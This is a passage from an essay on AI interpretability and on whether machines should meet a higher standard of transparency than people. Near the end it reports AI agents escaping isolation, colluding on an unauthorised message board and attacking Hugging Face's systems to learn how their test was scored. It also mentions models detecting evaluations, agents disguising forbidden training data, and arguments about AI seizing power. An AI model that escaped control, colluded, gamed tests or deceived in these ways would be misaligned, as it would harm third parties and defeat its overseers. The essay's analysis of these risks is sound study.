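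1a3orn adds that the known alternatives closest to networks would be harder to understand. If artificial neurons fired at irregular times, as neurons in brains do, a researcher would also have to work out the timing. If the weights were physical properties of a device instead of numbers in a file, just reading them might be a major project. Brains are harder to examine than networks for much the same reasons.

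The main claim is a prediction, because no other technology has reached GPT-4's level to allow a comparison. Any model at that level would plausibly be hard to understand, but it doesn't follow that all of them would be equally hard.

John Wentworth (2022) goes further in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, using a textbook example of a causal model. In the model, the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, and either can wet the pavement and make it slippery. The diagram looks easy to understand, but the program would calculate the same results if someone replaced "rain" and "sprinkler" with random strings of letters. A reader would then have to work out which node stands for rain, just as interpretability researchers have to work out what a unit in a network stands for.

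Labels can also give false confidence. The asthma column in the pneumonia records was labelled correctly, but its weight was a poor guide to how dangerous asthma is.

A reader who agreed with much of Wentworth's article commented that its title was too strong. If one model solves a problem with five unlabelled numbers and another needs 5,000, people can reasonably call the smaller one easier to interpret, but if they need a trillion and a quadrillion, nobody will understand either model. So the important question is how large a legible system would have to become to match a network.

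Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, illustrated this point in 2025 with the fact that tyres are usually black. If programmers have to write such facts into an AGI by hand, the program will be immensely long, because there are many kinds of tyre and they stop looking black when they are muddy. If the system learns the facts instead, the learning program may be short and clear, but so was the one that produced GPT-3, whose 175 billion weights are hard to understand. Byrnes imagined replacing those weights with 175 billion arrows in an unlabelled causal diagram. Knowing that one numbered node affects another with a strength of 0.034 would not help anyone understand the system.

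Byrnes and Wentworth are right about systems that learn both their parts and the connections between them, but designers can sometimes decide in advance what the parts mean. In 2015 Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum published a program that learned a new handwritten character from a single example, by working out which pen strokes could have produced it. It made mistakes 3.3 per cent of the time when picking out a new character from among 20, compared with 4.5 per cent for people. If its strokes were renamed, anyone could still see what they meant by watching the program draw them. The designers could use strokes as the parts because all the characters consist of them, but nobody has a comparable set of basic parts for everything that people write about.

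### What happened to XCON and Cyc

In 1980 the Digital Equipment Corporation began using XCON, a program that checked orders for its VAX computers and worked out how to fit the components together. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University had written it as a set of rules, each readable by a technician. One rule might add a power supply to a cabinet whose modules needed more power. The company later estimated that XCON and related programs were saving it about $40 million a year.

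XCON began with fewer than 1,000 rules. In 1987 Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen reported that it had about 6,200, and that about half of them changed every year as the company brought out new products. Several rules could apply at once, and the program chose between them partly by how specific they were and how recently the relevant facts had changed. Adding a rule could therefore change when an existing one took effect. The company eventually developed a stricter way of writing rules that made the order of the steps explicit.

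So XCON had a mild form of the entanglement that Sculley and colleagues found in machine learning. Its engineers still had an advantage over people who maintain neural networks, because they could find the rules involved and rewrite them. But keeping the program readable took a lot of work, even though it did only one job.

Cyc was a far more ambitious attempt. Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 to give computers common sense by writing down what everybody knows, such as that people can't be in two places at once. Its developers write assertions in a formal language and group them into contexts, so that Dracula can be a vampire in one context while vampires don't exist in another. When Cyc answers a question, it can list the assertions it used and the steps that led from them to the answer, which no language model can do reliably for its own calculation.

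The collection has grown to tens of millions of assertions. At one minute each, reading just ten million of them once would take about 83 working years of 2,000 hours:

10,000,000 ÷ 60 ÷ 2,000 ≈ 83

A team of 83 could read Cyc's ten million assertions in a year, and someone who wants to check one answer only has to read the assertions behind it. But two assertions that each look reasonable may together lead to a false conclusion. Ten million assertions form about 50 trillion pairs, and reading those at the same speed would take more than 400 million working years. Like the owners of a neural network, the owners of Cyc would have to rely heavily on tests to find faults that nobody suspects.

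Cyc found some commercial uses, but after four decades its range was still far narrower than a modern language model's. In 2023 Lenat and Marcus proposed combining the two. Cyc's record counts against the premise that a legible system can match a network's ability, but it doesn't settle the matter, because companies now spend vastly more on networks than anyone spent on Cyc, and another symbolic system might learn its assertions instead of waiting for people to write them. Someone would then have to check what it had learned, as Byrnes objected.

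### Legg's theorem on powerful predictors

Some people think a theorem in Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) has already settled the question.

The theorem concerns programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next digit. A predictor, p, learns a sequence if it makes only a limited number of mistakes and is right about every digit after that. Legg measures the complexity, K, of a sequence or a program by the length in bits of the shortest program that does the same thing. An endless row of 0s has very low complexity, because a tiny program can print it. His theorem is that

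if p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, then K(p) > n − c

where c is a constant that depends on neither p nor n. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of about n or more.

The proof builds a sequence that defeats the predictor. Whatever p predicts for the next digit, the sequence contains the opposite:

x₁ = 1 − p(nothing), x₂ = 1 − p(x₁), x₃ = 1 − p(x₁x₂), and so on

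Suppose p first guesses 0 and then always predicts a repeat of the last digit. The sequence begins with 1, so p predicts another 1. The next digit is therefore 0, p predicts another 0, and the digit after that is 1. The sequence alternates 1, 0, 1, 0 without end, a pattern a child could continue, but p gets every digit wrong.

A program that prints such a sequence needs only a copy of p and an instruction to reverse each prediction, so the sequence's complexity is at most K(p) + c. But p never learns this sequence. If p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, this one must have a complexity above n, so K(p) + c is greater than n.

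A short, elegant program that can learn every such sequence is therefore impossible when n is large. Legg infers that researchers will have to develop very general predictors mainly by experiment. He also proves that, once n passes a limit he puts at around 1,000, no one can prove within a given formal system that any particular predictor can learn all these sequences. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to derive a universally capable AI from mathematics alone, but it does not rule out proofs of more modest properties, such as that a program never sends an email without permission.

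The theorem does not show that a capable AI must be incomprehensible, because it only sets a minimum length for the program that does the learning. It does not determine how that program organises what it learns. Of two predictors of the same length, one might store its knowledge in an orderly index and the other in no clear order.

The theorem also applies only to predictors that can learn every sequence up to the complexity limit. A program that always predicts 0 can learn a sequence of a million random digits followed by endless 0s, although that sequence is far more complex than the program. The sequences that make a complex predictor necessary are exceptionally hard to compute. Legg proves that one fixed and fairly simple predictor can learn any sequence whose nth digit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to calculate, once n is large enough. For the hundredth digit, that allows about 10³⁰ steps.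 This predictor would be useless in practice because it tries every short program, but it shows that the theorem's limit on simple predictors comes from sequences that no computer could ever produce beyond the first few hundred digits.

Finally, a complex thing can be easy to understand. No short program can print a dictionary, yet anyone can look up a word in it. A very short program can also be hard to understand. One such program takes any positive whole number, halves it if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats. Every number tried so far eventually reaches 1, but mathematicians have not proved that every number does.

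### Restricting how people build a system

One person who replied to Byrnes used this number puzzle to argue for replacement. They said that people in every kind of engineering make complicated things secure by restricting how they build them, instead of building them in any way that works and trying to secure them later. For example, a programmer can ensure that a program stops by using only loops that run a fixed number of times, but someone who receives an arbitrary program may be unable to find out whether it will ever stop.

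Software offers good evidence for this approach. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a mathematical proof that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, matches its specification. They had designed the code with the proof in mind. The code is about 8,700 lines of C, the proof was about 200,000 lines, and the project took roughly 20 person-years. Nobody could have done the same for a typical operating system, which has millions of lines.

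The reply answers Byrnes only if someone finds restrictions that still allow general intelligence. A restriction can help if it suits the problem, as convolution does in image networks, where it makes the network easier to study and lets it learn from fewer examples. But if designers choose restrictions only because people find the result easier to read, they may rule out the methods that work best. Advocates of restriction can cite good precedents in secure software, but nobody has yet built a general intelligence this way.

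Others in the same discussion hoped for a compromise in which people could read an AI's goals but not its knowledge of the world. An AGI would have to know far more than anyone could read, but its goals might fit on a page. Early AI safety theorists often assumed they could separate the two. Nobody has found a place in a language model where the goals are stored separately from everything else.

Even a separate goal would have to refer to things in the world. Suppose a hospital gives a scheduling system the readable goal of having no patient wait more than four hours. The system still needs to recognise a patient, and if it learned to do so from the hospital's records, it may count people only once a clerk has registered them. It could then meet its goal by delaying registration. Anyone could read the goal, but they would need to understand part of the system's knowledge to see what the goal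 meant in practice.

### Networks in which most weights are zero

Some researchers still use neural networks but restrict their training to make them easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models at OpenAI on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each layer to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each unit then had few connections, which made the network less likely to spread one concept over many units.

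The researchers chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still do it. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. This is evidence against the strongest version of 1a3orn's claim, because both models learned from the same kind of text and one was much easier to analyze. Both models consist of matrices, though, so matrices themselves are not the problem.

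The smallest circuit for the quotation marks had nine connections. An early layer produces two signals. The first marks the position of the opening quotation mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later layer finds the marked position and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where the model outputs the matching mark.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. In simplified numbers, two open brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 100 give only 0.02. The researchers predicted that a long enough list would make the average so small that the model would leave out a bracket. Long lists did cause this error, both in that model and in ordinary models of similar ability. This is unusually good evidence that the researchers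 had understood the circuit, because nobody would have made the prediction without reading it.

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. At that ratio, a sparse equivalent of GPT-4 would cost at least $10 billion to train. Better methods might narrow the gap, but the researchers think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the leading ones. They would be content to reach the level of GPT-3, from 2020, and use the result to learn what to look for in other networks. In a later post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, lead author Leo Gao says he accepts the drawback of having to train a new model because the circuits come out so clean.

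Other researchers have since questioned how much of these models people can understand. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduced the main results but found evidence that the small circuits may not reflect what the full model does. This can happen because a search for the smallest set of parts that can do a task may find a method the full model doesn't use.

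Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested weights one at a time, without choosing a task first. They set a weight to zero and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule describing those places, such as "after a verb of speech". The rule passed if, on new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75 per cent of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid no more than 25 per cent.

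| Model | Nonzero weights with a rule that reliably passed (%) |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 15.0 |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories (Drori) | 9.6 |
| Ordinary, trained on the same stories (Drori) | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model trained on varied text | 0.4 |

Sparsity clearly helped, but most of the remaining weights still had no reliable description. The rule also explains only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. These models are also tiny. A newer design, *Sparse Transformer* (2026), has five layers and was trained on short children's stories, which limits how abstract its concepts can be. So far, sparse networks have come closer to being legible enough than to being capable enough.

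### Adding a layer of named concepts

The start-up Guide Labs claims to have largely avoided that drawback. In *Steerling-8B* (2026), it announced a language model with eight billion weights that can trace each piece of its output to the input, to concepts that people understand and to its training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company built it.

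They first used software to label more than a trillion tokens of text with about 33,000 concepts. They then inserted a layer near the end of the network, just before it chooses its words, and trained it to represent those concepts. In simplified form, the model's score for a possible word y is

score(y) = Σ aₖ (cₖ · w_y) + u · w_y

Here aₖ is how active concept k is, cₖ is the direction that represents it, and w_y is the direction for the word. The last term covers u, the part the named concepts leave out. If the word is "aspirin", the concept of medicine might add 1.2 to the score, chemistry 0.3 and the unnamed remainder 0.5, for a total of 2.0. A user can reduce the activity of the medicine concept and see the score fall.

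Madsen and colleagues report that the model scored within about 10 per cent of the average of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. In smaller experiments covering a thousandfold range of computation, the performance penalty from the concept layer did not grow with scale, and larger models relied more on the named concepts. If this continued, a large model would lose little performance by being legible. However, these are the company's own measurements, and the model is far smaller than the leading ones.

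The model is legible only in a modest sense. The concept layer accounts for 4 per cent of the weights, and nearly all the others belong to an ordinary network that computes how active each concept should be. A reader can see that the concept of medicine made "aspirin" more likely, but not how the network identified the passage as being about medicine. If the model had to find the capital of the state containing Dallas, the step of identifying the state as Texas might happen entirely in the unreadable part.

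A LessWrong post about the release, *Steerling-8B*, raises another worry, that training a model to match human labels might make it look interpretable while the labelled concepts have no real effect on its decisions. The formula partly addresses this, because every active concept adds to or subtracts from the scores. But it doesn't guarantee that a direction labelled "medicine" carries only information about medicine, so Wentworth's warning about labels applies here too.

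### Extracting and checking readable programs

Researchers can also train an ordinary network and then turn what it has learned into a conventional program. Eric Michaud, Isaac Liao and colleagues tried this in 2024 with small networks that had learned tasks such as adding binary numbers. Their software simplified each network, looked for a limited set of states that the network moved between, searched for formulas that connected one state to the next, and wrote the result as Python code. It succeeded on 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 could not solve when asked to write a program directly.

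A user can run such a program without the network, so only the program has to be understandable. But all the tasks had short exact solutions. If a network's knowledge of tyres, etiquette and tax law has no short description, the extracted program will be as long as Byrnes feared. Gao and colleagues also accept that some of what capable models do may have no simple description.

People can understand the symbolic part of a neurosymbolic system but not the neural network. Anyone could follow the planner that solved the Tower of Hanoi, but if the network misidentified a piece, the planner would produce a correct plan for the wrong puzzle. When a task depends more on perception and ordinary language, the network does more of the work, so people can follow less of it.

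In another design, the network finds answers and a readable program only checks them. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and wrote its solutions in Lean, a formal language for proofs. Lean checks every step with a small core program that people can inspect. Nobody has to know how the network found a proof, because a wrong proof will fail the check.

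A checker needs an exact statement of what counts as correct. People translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand, and an error in translation could have led AlphaProof to prove the wrong statement. The same year, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed extending the idea to AI that acts in the world. They would give the checker a mathematical model of the world and a formal description of what must not happen, and require a proof that the AI's actions stay within bounds. Somebody would have to write a model accurate enough for the proof to hold in the real world, which is hard for a power station and much harder for a city.

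In a hospital, a checker could easily reject a prescription above the maximum dose. It could not check whether a permitted dose was the right treatment unless someone could write down what makes a treatment right. The hospital would keep the network and replace only those of the network's decisions that people already know how to put into rules.

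## Whether machines should be held to a higher standard of transparency than people

When nobody can write rules for choosing the right treatment, a hospital has to decide whether to trust a neural network whose reasoning it cannot inspect. It already trusts doctors, even though it cannot inspect theirs either. People who make the trust argument deny that this precedent extends to AGI. They say an AGI would hold great power, which people should give only to something they can verify. Since nobody can verify an opaque network, they conclude that nobody should give that power to an AGI built from one.

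Whether a network can be verified depends on what counts as verification. If it means mathematical proof, as with the operating-system core seL4, nobody can verify a large network or a human leader such as a prime minister. If a good record in trials is enough, many networks with narrow jobs already pass. The argument therefore works only if there is a standard that people can meet and networks cannot, and a reason to adopt it.

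### Why Yudkowsky and Soares distrust networks

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, make the case most forcefully in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They stress that engineers grow an AI rather than design it. Training rewards certain behaviour on the training examples but does not determine what the system will pursue when circumstances change. People evolved a taste for sweet things because sugar supplied energy, then invented sweeteners that supply almost none. An AI trained to be helpful might similarly pursue something that coincided with helpfulness only during training.

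Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that testing can settle the matter. Developers can safely test an AI only while it is too weak to overpower them, but they need to know how it will behave once it is strong enough to do so. By then it could stop them from restoring an earlier version. Engineers face a similar problem with space probes, which they can test on the ground but often can't repair after launch. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments should ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every kind of thinking.

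Experiments lend some support to the claim about training, since a model trained on insecure code later praised Nazis. But a little retraining removed most of that misbehaviour, so a surprising result of training isn't always hard to reverse. The claim about testing assumes that the AI could resist its developers. One AGI with the abilities of a well-educated adult probably couldn't, but a hundred thousand copies working day and night with access to the company's computers might. An AGI's power would therefore depend heavily on how many copies people ran and which systems those copies were connected to.

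### The charge of a double standard

Parents don't design their children either, and examiners issue driving licences without inspecting anyone's brain. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, used this comparison to argue that AI is held to a double standard. They criticised, among others, a British House of Lords committee that had said in 2018 that nobody should deploy an AI with a substantial effect on people's lives unless it could fully explain its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay the use of neural networks.

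A judge who passes sentence may say that she gave great weight to the defendant's age, but she can't describe the process in her brain that set the weight, and nobody asks her to. Appeal courts seldom overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was honest, although that view may rest on little more than an impression. Zerilli and colleagues think the right level of explanation is the one people use with each other, in terms of beliefs and desires instead of neurons. A network's owner can often supply a similar explanation. For example, a car insurer can tell a driver that she would have got the cheapest rate if she had done no more than 10 per cent of her driving at night.

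Psychologists have found the double standard in ordinary people too. In three experiments by Bonezzi and colleagues (2022), people demanded less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. According to Young's (2022) summary for the British Psychological Society, the researchers suspect that people wrongly believe they understand how others decide. This mistake may explain the double standard, but there could still be a good reason to demand more transparency from machines.

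In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reduces the argument to two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as people are, and if so, it is a mistake to complain that it should be more transparent. He replies that the worry is about the way networks are opaque, which differs from the way people are, and not about the amount of opacity. Someone who has learned to live with one kind may have no idea how to live with the other.

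Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defended a double standard in 2022 with the example of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX that crashed in 2018 and killed 189 people. The plane's software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. Saying that the software "believed" the nose was too high would not help anybody prevent the next crash. Investigators needed to know that the designers had let the software rely on a single sensor. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that people can redesign software much more easily than a brain, and so bear more responsibility for how the software works.

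The Boeing example involves ordinary code, which the company's engineers could read and approved anyway. Being able to read the code helped mainly after the crash, when investigators could find the design fault and Boeing could change the software to compare two sensors. OpenAI could not do the same with GPT-4o's flattery, whose cause it never fully established.

Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue that some networks rely on combinations of inputs that no word describes, and that any explanation in everyday terms is therefore an approximation nobody can check. Researchers have since learned to check some explanations by changing features inside the network, but these checks cover only a small part of what a large network does.

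### Hinton's surgeon

In February 2020 Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, asked his Twitter followers to imagine that they had cancer and could choose between two surgeons. One was a black-box AI that couldn't explain how it worked but cured 90 per cent of patients, and the other was a human who cured 80 per cent. He asked whether the AI surgeon should be illegal. In a 2018 interview quoted in *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, a guide for forensic scientists, he had already opposed rules that would require AI systems to explain themselves.

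For every 1,000 patients, a ban would leave 100 uncured. It would also be easy to find out whether the difference was real. If each surgeon treated 1,000 patients chosen at random, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.016

or 1.6 percentage points, so chance would almost never produce a gap of ten. Most people with cancer would reasonably choose the AI, and it is hard to see why the law should stop them.

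The philosopher Alex John London had made the general case in 2019, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilizes mood. London contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where experts know the relevant causes well enough to explain why a bridge will stand. In medicine, a plausible explanation can be worse than none. For decades surgeons removed as much tissue as they could from women with breast cancer because they believed this would make the disease less likely to return, a theory that clinical trials eventually showed was wrong. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" when those models are less accurate.

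Lithium is a weaker precedent than it looks, because doctors decide who takes it. *Putting explainable AI in context* points out that machine-learning systems often make the diagnosis, in effect giving a second opinion, and may rely on correlations without distinguishing the spurious ones. The pneumonia networks were accurate too, yet a hospital that relied on them might have sent people with asthma home. Hinton's 90 per cent is a cure rate, so it includes the effects of acting on the AI's decisions, whereas developers more often report how well a system's answers match a set of labels.

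*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) is mainly about the gap between those two kinds of figure. Buijsman describes an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5 per cent of the time without help, and 53.9 per cent with advice from an AI that was right 86 per cent of the time. When they disagreed with the AI, they usually kept their own answer. In another experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Recruiters whose AI was 85 per cent accurate did worse than those whose AI was 75 per cent accurate, apparently because they stopped making an effort.

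These results show that a hospital can't predict its patients' outcomes from a model's accuracy alone. They don't show that explanations would help, and Buijsman accepts that current explanations are usually inadequate. He recommends using AI in roles where a person can still explain the final decision without referring to the network. For example, a radiologist might use a network to prioritize her scans but give her own reasons for every diagnosis. This approach would work for an AI assistant, but it would rule out Hinton's surgeon and most of what people want from AGI.

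Patients may want answers as well as a cure. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) argues against London that medicine involves relations between people, and that an opaque system leaves patients unable to ask important questions about their treatment. How much patients mind seems to vary. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, members of two citizens' juries saw little need for an AI to explain a diagnosis of stroke, since doctors don't usually explain one either. They cared more about explanations outside healthcare, where people could use them to improve their prospects. Specialists also disagree. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviewed 34 publications and found no consensus or trend towards one.

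Hinton's example refutes the claim that nobody should ever trust an opaque system with a life. But the surgeon has only one task, everyone agrees on what counts as success, and they can see within a few years whether a patient is cured. A government could not test an AGI on many other countries before putting it in charge of its own economy or army.

### What people know about each other

A British driving test can last only about 40 minutes because the examiner and candidate share a psychology, so the examiner can safely assume the candidate has most of the abilities she doesn't test. She doesn't check whether the candidate can tell the moon from a traffic light, because any person who can steer through a busy junction can do that too. By contrast, Buijsman mentions a Tesla whose software mistook a full moon for an amber light and slowed the car on the motorway.

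Nick Chater and Simon Myers make a similar point in an article for Warwick Business School. People have much the same brains, bodies and evolutionary history, so they can reasonably expect others to have goals and beliefs roughly like their own. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* adds that knowledge of social norms often explains a decision even when the person who made it can't. For example, a patient who knows that doctors fear being sued can guess why her doctor ordered an unnecessary scan.

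Long experience matters as much as resemblance. Over centuries, people have learned how other people go wrong and have built institutions to allow for it. Companies have different employees approve and make payments to guard against greed, and airlines limit pilots' hours to guard against fatigue. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how neural networks go wrong.

But familiarity can also mislead. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered an estimated 250 patients between the 1970s and 1998, many of whom trusted him completely. Statisticians later calculated that routine monitoring of death rates could have raised the alarm many years earlier. In that case, monitoring outcomes would have protected patients better than their own judgment of him did.

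Chater and Myers recommend testing an AI much as people test each other, by asking for reasons, changing an assumption to see what happens, and looking for contradictions over time. They admit that a capable system could pass all these checks and still be unreliable or deceptive. Harold Shipman, a British doctor who murdered many of his patients, would have passed the same checks.

### Power and the people who carry out orders

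One argument for holding machines to a higher standard is that a person's decisions can affect only so many others. A surgeon, for example, operates on one patient at a time and has to sleep. Zerilli and colleagues reply that some people have far more power than a surgeon. A supreme court's ruling binds a whole country, and a head of government can send an army to war. They think the required standard of transparency should depend on what is at stake, whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

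Their principle is less helpful to AGI than it first appears. An AGI with as much power as a head of government would have to meet the standard of transparency appropriate to a head of government. People have reason to want that standard to be higher than it is now, because those who have held such power have a poor record.

Powerful people also depend on others to carry out their orders. A president who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd needs them to obey, and soldiers sometimes refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned in a 2025 report, *AI-Enabled Coups*, that this check would disappear if machines replaced the soldiers and officials who might refuse.

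### Punishment and liability

One argument for demanding more transparency from networks than from people is that nobody can imprison a network, whereas a surgeon who operates while drunk can lose her licence or go to prison. Zerilli and colleagues are unconvinced, because they think society threatens people with punishment only to counteract motives that lead them astray, and that machines have no such motives.

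That was reasonable to say about the risk-scoring tools of 2019, but training by reward can give a network a tendency much like a bad motive. For example, a few of the AI agents that searched for ways to correct other models disguised forbidden training data.

The law can still hold the developer responsible. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a product was defective, and a defect is likely, a court can presume one. Opacity can then count against the company instead of the victim, which gives the company a reason to reduce it. But liability would do little to deter a developer from taking a small risk of a catastrophe that would cause far more damage than it could pay for, or leave nobody alive to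 sue.

### The duty to give reasons

Clients often take a solicitor's advice without asking how she arrived at it. *Metarules, Judgment and the Algorithmic Future of Financial Regulation in the UK* argues that they can do so because she works under professional rules and must justify the advice if required to. The psychological evidence suggests that her justification might be partly false, but the duty to give one may still be worth having.

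Uwe Peters argued in 2022 that giving a reason changes what a person does next. Suppose a manager says she turned down an applicant for lack of experience. Her colleagues will call her inconsistent if she then hires somebody with even less, so she has a motive to make experience count from then on. Peters cites follow-ups to the choice blindness experiments, in which people who had explained why they preferred a face they had actually rejected tended to choose that face when asked again. In another study, researchers secretly altered people's answers to political questions, and the people still held the altered views a week later, especially if they had given reasons for them.

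An explanation program added to a network has no such effect on the network's behavior. If the program attributes a prisoner's risk score to his age when the network used his ethnicity, the network will go on using ethnicity. Peters concludes that people are sometimes more transparent than machines, and that people may trust machines more than they should when the machines give human-sounding reasons.

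His argument is stronger for future decisions than for past ones. The first applicant still doesn't know why the manager rejected her, and if the real reason was her accent, the manager's false reason hides that. The argument also fits chatbots less well than the separate explanation programs he had in mind. A chatbot that gives a reason can read it later in the same conversation and act consistently with it. But that commitment usually ends with the conversation, and another copy of the same model may give the next user a different reason.

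Jocelyn Maclure criticised the human comparison on different grounds in a 2021 article, arguing that it sets one brain against one network and ignores the institutions in which people reason. A judge, for example, hears both sides, publishes her reasons and knows that a higher court may review them. Maclure wants the law to require any organisation that automates important decisions to show that it can explain and justify them.

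Zerilli and colleagues had tried to answer this kind of objection in advance. They say that groups demand justifications but may accept bad ones. They cite a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which people asked to jump the queue for a photocopier. Adding "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, worked much better than giving no reason when the person wanted to copy five pages, but made no difference when the person wanted to copy 20. People seem to listen to the reason when they care about the result, as most people do with a prison sentence.

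An organisation could meet Maclure's requirement without making the network itself readable, by having staff who review each case and can overturn the result. A bank could do this for loans. It would be much harder for a company whose AGI made a million decisions an hour, unless other machines did most of the reviewing.

### One flaw in every copy

Suppose that 1,000 surgeons each operate on one patient, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others. On average 10 patients will suffer, and the standard deviation, a measure of how far the number typically strays from the average, is

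√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3.1

Fewer than 2 in 1,000 such groups would have more than 20 failures. If copies of one model performed all the operations, with a 1 per cent chance of a flaw that made every operation fail, the average would still be 10. But either none or all 1,000 of the operations would fail, and the standard deviation would be about 99.5.

A hospital that looked only at the average would see no difference between the surgeons and the model. But the difference might be very large for a country, which can recover more easily from 10 failures every year than from a disaster that affects everybody at once.

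Real cases lie between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between any two failures, the standard deviation for n operations with failure rate p is

√(n · p · (1 − p) · (1 + (n − 1) · ρ))

Even with ρ at 0.05, which is close to independence, the standard deviation is about 22. Surgeons aren't independent either, because they learn from the same textbooks. Those who removed too much tissue from women with breast cancer were all following the same mistaken theory. Copies of a model will usually have a higher correlation, since they share every weight. The 737 MAX had the same problem, because every aircraft of the type carried the same software. A second one crashed in March 2019, less than five months after the first, and killed another 157 people.

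The calculation also assumes that nobody intervenes. If the 1,000 operations take place one after another, and the hospital stops after three failures in a row, a universal flaw will harm 3 patients instead of 1,000. With a 1 per cent chance of the flaw, the average is 0.03 patients harmed, compared with 10 for the surgeons. Early detection can make it an advantage that all the copies share a flaw, because engineers who find it in one have found it in all of them. This doesn't help when the harm takes years to appear or occurs everywhere on the same day.

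### Testing a model a million times

A flaw that always made operations fail would show up in the first test. People can test a model far more thoroughly than any surgeon, at least on work that a computer can simulate. If a system passes n independent tests without failing, the highest failure rate p that remains plausible at the usual 95 per cent level satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

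A surgeon who has performed 300 operations without a failure could still have a failure rate of 1 per cent. A model that has handled a million cases without a failure probably fails fewer than 3 times in a million. Employers don't have evidence that strong about job applicants. The surgeon may also change later through age, drink or boredom, while the model will stay the same.

The formula holds only if the tests resemble the cases the model will meet in use, and few testers would have thought to try the cookery model on a fishing trip. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better as a result. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes remarked during safety evaluations that it was being tested. Learner drivers also behave better in front of an examiner, but the examiner knows roughly how they drive at other times.

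Repeated tests are least useful against the danger that most concerns Yudkowsky and Soares, which is a model seizing power. Developers cannot safely give a model a real opportunity to do this, and a model capable of it might recognize that a simulated opportunity was fake.

### Many copies acting together

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, showed that copies can work together as well as fail in the same way. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large number of agents when some of them broke into Hugging Face's real systems. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

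Some 500 of the 1,200 agents took no part, so the correlation between them, as used in the earlier calculation, was well below 1. But the 700 or so that joined could pass on what they had found and divide up the work, rather than each making the same mistake separately. People conspire too, but a human conspirator has to find willing partners and worry that others will report the plan. It is hard to imagine 700 employees of one company joining a burglary within days without anyone reporting it.

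The incident is better evidence about control than about opacity. OpenAI could have prevented it with stronger isolation, without understanding the models' weights, and METR could reconstruct much of what happened from the agents' messages and written reasoning. But readable messages are of little use unless someone reads them in time, and OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

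### What developers offer in place of understanding

Since developers can't fully explain their models, some now propose to justify them in other ways. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases, which are written arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. British law has required one for every offshore oil and gas installation since the early 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to make the case, so the regulator doesn't have to prove that the platform is dangerous.

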